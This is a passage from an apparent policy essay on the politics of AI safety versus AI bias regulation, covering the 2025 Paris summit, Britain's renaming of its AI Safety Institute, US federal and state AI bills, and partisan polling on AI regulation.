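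France wanted to move the summit's focus away from AI safety for reasons unrelated to American complaints about "woke AI", but it still took some part in work on the subject. In May 2024 it had issued a joint declaration with China that touched on existential risk, and a week before the summit it announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute. India, the next host, held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

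### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day, for about fifteen minutes. He said near the start that he had come to discuss opportunity instead of safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He thought gatherings of this kind were usually "too risk averse". He then promised that American technology would remain the world's standard, the administration would avoid excessive regulation, AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and workers would gain.

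His complaints about regulation were mostly about Europe. He objected to the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online, and to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, whose costs he thought small firms could not bear. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk. He did not mention the AI Act, which covers that risk and had begun to take effect nine days earlier. He accepted that governments should stop a predator from reaching a child online, but thought it quite different to keep an adult from reading an opinion that officials consider misinformation.

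Vance's best-known line came in a passage about energy. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but that building power plants and chip factories would. He did not mention bias at that point.

Two minutes later Vance raised safety and bias almost together. He warned of "massive players" who wanted to use AI to censor people or control their thoughts, and said that those pressing hardest for regulation were very often companies that already led the market. When such a company asks for "safety regulations", he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In the next sentence he said that governments, businesses and non-profit groups had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". His examples were image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women.

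Large technology companies connect the two passages. In Vance's account, they ask for safety rules for their own advantage and build their politics into their products. He did not claim that safety rules had caused the odd pictures, or that people who feared catastrophe shared the politics behind them. He never mentioned biological weapons, extinction or loss of control. Cruz had searched Biden's order for places where the weapons provisions served a programme on speech, whereas Vance only put the two subjects next to each other. A listener could easily have concluded that safety was one of the "social agendas", but Vance did not argue this.

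Vance's case against safety rules did not depend on the speech's references to bias. He argued that the rules slow growth, favour incumbents and distract from energy. Andreessen had already made the argument about incumbents, and the French commission had used a version of it against the United States. Because people with no interest in American quarrels over race and gender had reached the same conclusion, Vance's version is poor evidence for the taint explanation.

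The argument has a factual weakness. The blogger thezvi replied in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had opposed every relevant regulation, publicly and privately, and that Anthropic and Musk had given only lukewarm support. His claim about private lobbying is hard to check. But several of these companies had asked Congress to make the US AISI permanent, and its tests were voluntary, so they were at least more willing to support testing than binding rules. University of Oxford researchers, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, read Vance's appeal to fairness between large and small firms as a point about antitrust. They thought his ethical arguments could support some kinds of regulation, whether he intended it or not.

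Vance did accept that AI could be dangerous in an adversary's hands. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI "capabilities that threaten all of our people". The administration took a similar position on weapons tests in July. In his closing story about the Marquis de Lafayette, which thezvi quotes, Vance described AI as something that "could be conceived as dangerous", and warned that holding back would endanger what the American founders had begun.

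Vance's admirers heard a single argument in his speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day as his speech, praised him for rejecting regulation that was European, "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting". People who held that view saw precaution and censorship as faults of the same style of government, so they could oppose rules on both fairness and catastrophic risk even if the two causes were not allied.

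### The declaration and the two refusals

France had settled the text before Vance arrived. The Council of the EU's secretariat sent member states a copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February, with a small change to the title. Transformer reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the final version was identical to the draft it had leaked the week before.

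The signatories said they wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe, trustworthy, good for jobs and environmentally sustainable. They also wanted to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI. The concrete steps were modest: a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, more discussion of AI's environmental effects, and a network of observatories to study its effect on work. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China. Only 29 had signed at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The text was short and vague, which made it easier for so many to agree, and it had almost nothing on weapons or loss of control.

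The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Nine months earlier, under Biden, the United States had joined the Seoul declaration, which called for promoting "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI. The American position on such language had plainly changed with the president. Much of what the French meant by "inclusive" was access for poorer countries, but the word had become hard for a Trump official to endorse.

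The American refusal to sign was partisan and partly about something close to fairness, but it did little harm to work on catastrophic risk because the declaration offered that work nothing. thezvi goes further and claims that the American delegation had demanded that catastrophic risk stay out of the text, then refused to sign because of "DEI-flavored talk". He does not say how he knew. If he was right, American officials objected to each cause separately. Bouverot, who had dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", would have needed little persuading to leave it out.

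Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" and denied that the decision was about the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the declaration's environmental language seems unlikely to have been the reason.

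Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the declaration. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with "our US partners". This shows how businesses understood the decision, though not necessarily what Downing Street intended.

### Why safety advocates disliked the declaration too

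Many who had celebrated Bletchley thought the French text was worse than no text. Transformer reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the summit a "belly-flop". The institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had urged countries not to sign the text.

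Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the next one should cover democracies' lead over their rivals, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval, according to Euronews (2025). He was willing to put other causes on the agenda alongside AI risk, but the ones he chose were geopolitics and jobs. Yoshua Bengio had led an international scientific report on AI safety, which was published days before the summit and given a side event by the organisers. He said that science showed major risks and that leaders had to take them much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

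Some advocates who feared an AI catastrophe blamed the causes that had displaced theirs in the French government's document, using the vocabulary of Republican critics. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, wrote that the United States should not sign the leaked draft if it replaced weapons and loss of control with "DEI stuff". thezvi quotes a later post whose writer was proud of both refusals to sign because the text had put "inclusivity" ahead of serious dangers.

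They were complaining that another cause had displaced theirs on the agenda, which can happen without anyone disliking a cause for its associations. Their description of that other cause was imprecise, however. France had given the space mainly to investment, access, jobs and energy, and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. People who wanted governments to stop unfair tenant screening or wrongful arrests got hardly more from the summit than Russell did.

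Opponents of catastrophic-risk work regretted the refusals for the opposite reason. According to *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, published by Tech Policy Press, the American and British governments could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks" by signing.

Companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs by the time of the Paris meeting or soon after. CSIS noted that none of the companies presented their frameworks on stage in Paris, where they preferred to show new products.

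### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the Labour minister for science and technology, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later he gave Parliament his reasons in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

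In the statement, Kyle wrote that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In the letter he described a limit on future work instead, writing that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A spokesperson for his department told UKTN, a British technology news site, that bias and free speech had "never been priorities" and that the government was now making this explicit.

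That account leaves out Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would examine harms such as bias. The table compares the institute's founding plan with Kyle's two documents.

| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | Kyle's documents, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | One of four areas of testing | The leading examples of the institute's work |
| Loss of control | One of four areas | Kept, as a possible danger "from the models themselves" |
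| Strength of safeguards | One of four areas | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the area on societal impacts | Left to other programmes in the department |
| Manipulation and damage to democracy | Part of the area on societal impacts | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not an area of its own | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |

The institute had also done a little work on bias. In early 2024, it explained how it tested models and gave as one example a study of whether chatbots offered different career advice to students of different class and sex. A single example doesn't show that bias was a priority, so the spokesperson may have been right about where the effort went. But Kyle did narrow the remit, and he presented the change as a clarification.

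Kyle also included fraud and child abuse images in the institute's work, and these harm individuals now, as wrongful arrests do. After February 2025, Britain therefore still had one institution for both present harms and catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, with crime in place of bias. Hardly anyone in British politics opposes work against child abuse, whereas a body that judges bias has to decide what counts as fair, which Kyle was careful to say was not the institute's job.

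The mention of free speech is odd, because the founding plan gave the institute no work on it. The closest topics in the plan were manipulation and damage to democracy. Kyle was denying an accusation that American critics had made against American agencies. Vance spoke at the same conference that day and criticised European governments, including Britain's, over free speech. Kyle's department must have prepared the change before hearing him, but the American complaint was already familiar, and there had been rumours in Paris that the US AISI would also drop "safety" from its name.

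### The reasons ministers offered

Kyle's weakest explanation was that the change brought Britain "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no survey and did not explain why the public would have expectations of a technical body that few people outside AI had heard of. People probably do expect a government laboratory to look for weapons before it looks for biased career advice, but that is not a reason to forbid it from looking for bias.

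The written statement opens with the government's plan for AI to bring prosperity and says that prosperity depends on security. This argument makes sense for a cabinet that had promised investment, and it explains the warmer tone and the absence of new duties on companies. It does not explain why the government dropped bias as a concern, since businesses that buy hiring or lending software have good reason to want it tested for discrimination.

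Relations with Washington would explain both the timing and the reference to free speech. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* lists the renaming among the effects of Vance's speech, since it came three days later. That is too little time for a department to invent a policy, and the order of events does not prove a cause. Other evidence is more suggestive. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, Britain hoped to escape them, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer was due at the White House on 27 February. In his statement, Kyle praised American companies for leading the way on security risks. He also promised to test models from any country, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Western governments with a cheap and capable model.

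Downing Street's denial concerned the Paris declaration, and no minister has said that the new name was meant to please Trump's administration. Most likely, officials already wanted a narrower remit, and the change of government in Washington made it a convenient time to announce one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the time it renamed the institute. That delay hurt catastrophic-risk policy more than the new name did, and an association with bias cannot explain it, because the promise did not mention bias.

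### Critics and the chair's answer

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the rebranding a disappointing "downgrade of ethical considerations". Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, told UKTN that it was "simply incorrect" to treat transparency and bias as separate from safe AI, because security and transparency reinforce each other. He worried that ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies. He had also criticised the refusal to sign in Paris, which he thought put Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI at risk.

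Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and he doubted that it had a plan to deal with harms from bias elsewhere. The founding plan for the government's institute had named his organisation as a partner for studying how AI systems behave once people are using them.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered in the government's announcement that the institute had focused on security from the start and that its scientists had always concentrated on serious risks to the public. His answer fits the staff he had hired and most of what they had published, but it does not address Dudfield's argument about what the institute ought to examine. It also would not have reassured people who had supported the institute in 2023 because Sunak said it would study bias. Those supporters had been part of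 the case for bridging, and the government was now telling them that bias had never been much of a priority.

### What happened to the two kinds of work

Work on catastrophic risk grew in Britain after the renaming. The institute has put its funding at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than a hundred, which makes it several times the size of the American institute that Trump inherited. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced systems under human control. The project started with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic, and had about £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. Kyle had cited Bengio's report and spoken of dangers from the models themselves, and the government went on to fund work on those dangers. Lutnick left out loss of control when he described CAISI's work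 four months after Kyle's remarks.

In December 2025 the institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models. The best models completed about half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The report also covered biology and chemistry, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to copy themselves. It still covered some social questions, including political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the new name had not confined the staff to weapons and crime.

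Bias received much less. Kyle pointed to two programmes in his department: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing bias, and work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that a system does what its makers claim. Both already existed, so neither replaced what the institute had dropped. The Conservatives had opened the Challenge in October 2023, with up to £400,000 for the whole competition. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can act against discrimination by a landlord or employer who uses AI, but they do not test frontier models before release. In response to Full Fact's criticism, the department promised to support "market innovation and regulators", UKTN reported, but Kyle named no public body to take over testing the largest models for bias.

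### A Labour government's choice

The Conservative government that set up Britain's institute included bias in its work, and a Labour government removed it. We would expect the reverse if opposition to pairing bias with catastrophic risk were simply the right attacking a left-wing cause. Labour did not oppose anti-discrimination law, and Kyle continued to fund work on fairness. He seems to have thought either that the institute would do better with one kind of task or that work on bias would cause him trouble, and neither view implies hostility to fairness.

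The American dispute may still have influenced the British government indirectly. The government needed a trade deal, so it had reason to avoid running an institute that Republicans might call a censor, even if none of its own voters used the word. If so, Labour was protecting the institute from that label, and it succeeded, because the work on weapons and loss of control gained money and kept its standing.

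But the British case does not show that the institute would have suffered if it had kept working on bias. It had grown from 2023 to 2025 with bias in its remit, under ministers of both parties, and had kept its access to American laboratories. France, where nobody had tied fairness to catastrophic risk as Biden did, had already done more to push catastrophic risk off the international agenda than Britain did by renaming its institute.

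## Bills with and without bias provisions

Peter Kyle narrowed the remit of Britain's institute by announcement, without a vote in Parliament. American legislators have voted on several kinds of AI bill since 2024, and their votes are a rough natural experiment. Some bills dealt with dangers from frontier models, others with discrimination by the software that employers and landlords use. If the taint explanation is right, Republicans should have treated the frontier bills better than the discrimination bills. They should also have come to support a testing bill once it was clear that it would not promote work on bias.

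A federal bill to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent is the closest thing to a proper test. The original bill barely mentioned bias, and a committee then added a ban on federal work against bias.

### A testing bill with sponsors from both parties

Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. By the end of the year its sponsors were four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The Republicans were Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

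The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* gave the institute no power over companies. The institute was to study how to measure the safety and security of AI systems, test models, and publish voluntary guidelines. One guideline would help ensure that AI did not violate "privacy rights or other rights", which is the closest the institute's list of functions came to mentioning bias. The sponsors may have avoided the subject on purpose. Their definition of red-teaming follows Biden's order almost word for word, but shortens "harmful or discriminatory outputs" to "harmful outputs". The list of functions does not mention biological weapons either.

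When the Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill on 31 July 2024, Ted Cruz tried to amend it to cancel Biden's order. The committee blocked his amendment 14–12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*. Cantwell objected that the order was not in any of the legislation before the committee. Given the party-line vote, Young apparently voted to cancel the order, even though he was sponsoring a bill to preserve the institute that carried out some of the order's work.

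Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) describes a Cruz amendment that would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order "or anything similar", and reports that no other senator supported it. Unless one of the reports is wrong, this is not the amendment that won 12 votes. If both reports are right, Cruz's Republican colleagues were willing to cancel Biden's order but not to give up the bill to do so.

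Few of Cruz's other objections to the bill concerned bias. He tried to remove the institute itself, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. He also wanted Congress to approve any international agreement on AI, because he thought officials would use such agreements to bring in European regulation. That proposal failed, and Young was the only Republican to vote against it. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that Cruz also tried to remove environmental impact assessments, which he called a certain way to surrender to China. The committee rejected that too.

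### The "no woke AI" amendment

One of the amendments Cruz won, which he called "no woke AI", would have had the president issue a directive within seven days forbidding federal agencies to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen ideas. Nine of them repeat, nearly word for word, the list of "divisive concepts" in Trump's 2020 order on diversity training, including the ideas that one race is superior to another and that the United States is fundamentally racist.

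The remaining four concern AI, and would have changed much more. They would have barred agencies from encouraging companies to design systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts", to adjust their data for that purpose, or to check for such impacts before deploying a system. A disparate impact arises when a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group, as a tenant-screening score can. Agencies also could not have reviewed a company's data for what the agencies considered bias or misinformation. The amendment would therefore have blocked much of the guidance Biden had asked the housing and labour departments to write.

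Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, wrote that the amendment "guts" Biden's order and any future federal action on AI, according to IT Brew. His description fits the civil-rights provisions, but the amendment would have left the model reporting and biosecurity studies unchanged.

The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The Democrats could have defeated it, as they had the amendment on Biden's order. A committee spokesperson said that Cantwell had accepted it to avoid giving Cruz a platform or delaying the committee, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". The committee then approved the bill, also by voice vote.

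The Democrats' concession was tactical, but it produced a bill that would have set up a testing institute and banned federal work on bias. The sponsors went further than the imagined legislature of 100 members, which won back everyone who wanted only testing just by removing the bias rules.

### How the bill ended

After the election, supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, was "very optimistic", according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. The House version would also have renamed the institute, as Howard Lutnick later did. Rounds argued that keeping AI experts at NIST would save every agency from hiring its own.

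Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans objected, and the bill was left out of the defence bill. Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December with some AI provisions, which Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) describes as pilot programmes and other measures to help the armed forces adopt AI. Cantwell sent the Future of AI Innovation Act to the full Senate the same day, too late for a vote.

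According to Axios, Cruz saw the bill as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. He still objected to its origin after the content he had called woke was removed. The bill therefore did suffer from an association, mainly with Biden. Young said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection and that he was "happy to call it something else". Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, gave a simpler explanation, that Republicans never want to sign anything that might cost money or look like regulation. Neither version of the bill included dedicated funding.

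Cruz objected even to voluntary measures at a hearing in May 2025. He called standards a "code word for regulation" and described official guidance on AI as Orwellian, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Someone with that view of standards has no reason to support an institute that writes them, regardless of how they address race.

But Cruz did not speak for every Republican. Young, Blackburn, Wicker, Rounds and Obernolte all formally backed a permanent institute. Late in a session, leaders favour bills that will not delay the defence bill, so a few determined senators can stop one that would probably win a majority. The bill's failure is therefore good evidence of Cruz's views but weaker evidence of his party's.

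Cantwell, Young, John Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced the bill in February 2026, and this version would make CAISI permanent. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, does not mention bias and still refers once to the "NIST AI Safety Institute", presumably by mistake. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, wrote that the bill fitted Trump's AI Action Plan. The Software & Information Industry Association pointed out that the UK AISI had ten times CAISI's staff and money.

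By then the bill had a name the administration had chosen, a task it supported, and industry backing. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in September. The new name had achieved little in Congress, although seven months without progress is not evidence of hostility, since Congress passes few bills of any kind.

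Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan produced a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. Its first part covers the governance of frontier models and begins with definitions and CAISI.

### State laws on frontier models and on discrimination

State legislators have passed more AI laws than Congress, and they have mostly addressed AI bias and catastrophic risk in separate bills. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let them be sued over mass casualties. It contained no rules on discrimination. The state Senate first voted for it in May, 32 to 1, so at most one Republican voted no at that stage.

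Opposition grew over the summer as AI companies and investors campaigned against the bill. Much of it came from Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, while Elon Musk supported the bill. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it in September. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), he thought it too expansive and a burden on AI companies. The bill was the most ambitious frontier AI bill of 2024, and its defeat did not depend on complaints about "woke AI".

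Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the liability rules that companies had fought hardest.

The best evidence of Republican support for a frontier AI law comes from New York. The state Senate passed the RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports, by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted for it, though they had little to lose because Democrats could have passed the bill without them. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

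Colorado's law is the main example of one with bias provisions. Democrats passed it in May 2024. It requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it but publicly expressed reservations. After businesses complained, legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June. In Virginia, a Democratic legislature passed a similar bill, which the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed in March 2025 because he thought it would discourage investment and new jobs. Newsom had given much the same reason for vetoing a frontier AI bill.

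Texas is more informative because Republicans controlled the whole process. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed a Responsible AI Governance Act that resembled Colorado's law. It would have required private companies to assess high-risk systems and guard against discriminatory results. Free-market groups and businesses attacked it, and in March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower bill, which became law that June.

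The Texas law forbids companies to develop AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. It also bans government "social scores", tools that incite self-harm or crime, and some uses of AI to limit access to political content, according to The Texas Tribune. The last ban addresses the Republican complaint about censorship.

Texas Republicans would accept a law against AI discrimination if it covered only deliberate discrimination. Cruz's amendment made the same distinction, since its four clauses on AI mostly targeted disparate impact. But most AI bias is unintended, so such a law would do little for a tenant with an unfair score.

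Some Texas Republicans then defended the law against their own party in Washington. In November 2025 nine Republican and seven Democratic state senators wrote to Cruz and John Cornyn, the state's US senators, to oppose any federal moratorium on state AI laws. They said a moratorium would undo work that included preventing child pornography, protecting privacy and "preventing discrimination". Angela Paxton, who led the group, said she wanted Texas to lead in AI but not in "AI generated child porn".

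None of these state laws covered both AI bias and catastrophic risk, so they can show which cause Republicans preferred when each came up alone, but not how many votes a joint bill would have lost.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on nearly all state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. If members had objected only to bias rules, they could have overridden Colorado's and left California alone. The moratorium covered state rules on "artificial intelligence models", which would include frontier laws, and on "automated decision systems", the usual term for software that screens tenants or job applicants.

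Senate rules let a budget bill pass with 50 votes, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. To fit the rules, Cruz turned the ban on state AI regulation into a condition on federal funding, as The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) explains. The Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes and light regulation, backed him. It said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". The group gave the same reason for stopping the state best known for regulating frontier AI and the state best known for regulating AI bias.

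Other Republicans thought the moratorium went too far. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy a musician's voice. She and Cruz negotiated a compromise that exempted some state laws if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that a law written specifically about AI would almost always burden it disproportionately, so the exemption might not save the laws Blackburn cared about. Cantwell said the measure could also reach state civil-rights laws, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

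Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal. Before voting to remove it himself, Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and transgender and left-wing groups that he accused of trying to "mandate woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him.

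The vote was on state AI laws of every kind, and Republicans may have been concerned about children, musicians or states' rights, so it is poor evidence that they supported either bias laws or frontier laws. It suggests that the charge of "woke AI" was not enough to keep Republicans united when it conflicted with interests they cared about more.

Trump made the same charge that autumn, when supporters tried to put a similar measure into the defence bill. He wrote on social media that some states were trying to embed "DEI ideology" in AI, according to *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian publication. In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill would not include the measure. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited the outcome to a coalition of parents, faith leaders, unions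 and state lawmakers from both parties.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December. The order sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatens to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Texas could lose up to $3.3 billion.

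The order singles out bias. Its only example of a state law is Colorado's, which it says may force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", a phrase that plainly refers to bias rules. But it also told the department to identify laws that might force companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. That could cover frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. The order exempts state laws on child safety from its proposals for Congress, but not laws on bioweapons or loss of control.

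The administration's public argument was about bias, but its legal instructions could reach laws with and without bias provisions. An opponent of regulation who wanted to persuade the public would have had good reason to do this, since a law that forces AI to produce falsehoods sounds worse than one that adds paperwork. Someone who objected mainly to Colorado's law would not have needed the second instruction.

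Six days later a group of senators introduced a bill to deny the order funding. The bill's co-sponsors were nine Democrats and one independent, according to AIP's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025). None of the Republicans who had refused to write a moratorium into law sponsored this bill against their president's order.

### What else differed between the bills

| Measure | Content | Republican votes for and against | Outcome |
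|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to cancel Biden's order, Senate committee, 2024 | Would end an order covering both causes | 12 for, none against | Failed, 14–12 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Voluntary testing, with a ban on federal equity guidance | Voice vote, no count; four Republican sponsors | No floor vote; 2026 version had not advanced by September |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Binding frontier rules | At most one against in the first Senate vote | Vetoed by a Democrat |
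| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier disclosure and incident reports | Democrats could pass it alone | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier safety plans and incident reports | At least 17 for, at most one against in the Senate | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Colorado's law, 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | Democrats could pass it alone | Signed; start postponed to June 2026 |
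| Texas act as filed, 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination, including unintended | No vote | Replaced by its Republican sponsor |
| Texas act as passed, 2025 | Deliberate discrimination, self-harm, social scores, speech | Support from both parties | In force |
| Removal of the federal moratorium, Senate, 2025 | Would keep state AI laws of every kind | 52 for, 1 against | Passed, 99–1 |

The table appears to support part of the taint explanation. Republicans voted for a frontier law in New York, while in Texas a Republican gave up a broad bias bill. But the two kinds of law also differ in whom they affect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of very large companies. A law like Colorado's applies to employers, banks, insurers and landlords across the state, many of whom can complain to their own representative. Republicans could have opposed it for that reason, regardless of their views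 on race.

Which party controls the state also matters. Every frontier law in the table comes from a state that Democrats govern, and the only Republican-controlled legislature in the table wrote a narrow bias law. To separate the effect of party from that of subject, one would want votes by Republican-controlled legislatures on a law like the RAISE Act and on a Colorado-style bill that kept its rules on unintended discrimination. Capriglione withdrew his Colorado-style bill before the Texas House could vote on it.

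Companies' positions do not predict the results well either. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the federal bill days before the committee approved it, but it still died. Companies fought SB 1047 and won, although the governor who vetoed it was a Democrat. Timing could explain some of the remaining differences, because California's legislators were able to learn from the vetoed bill when they wrote SB 53, and models had become much more capable by then.

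## Polls and experiments on party and AI risk

American legislators answer to party leaders and donors as well as voters, so how they vote in office is a weak guide to public opinion on AI. In polls from 2024 to 2026, most Republican voters wanted the government to regulate AI and to test powerful models. It is harder to tell whether mentioning bias would change their minds, because there seems to be no published poll or experiment in which comparable groups were asked the same question with and without a mention of bias.

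### Concern, regulation and trust

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Two years earlier the figures had been 59% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats. Republican concern fell while the party's leaders were attacking Biden's AI policy, as it would if voters were following them, but only to about the Democrats' level.

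Party matters more when a question is about the regulator. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Some of the Republican distrust in 2024 was probably distrust of a Democratic administration, which would have remained even if that administration had dropped bias as a concern from its AI policy.

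Question wording can even reverse the gap between the parties. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In a Vanderbilt University poll that March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). People who are asked whether the government has done "too little" are being asked to judge Trump's record, which Republicans had reason to avoid criticising.

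Most Republicans do not seem to mind the word "safety", although officials removed it from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, note that the survey did not ask which rules people had in mind. Some may have been thinking only of their own data.

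### Catastrophe and testing

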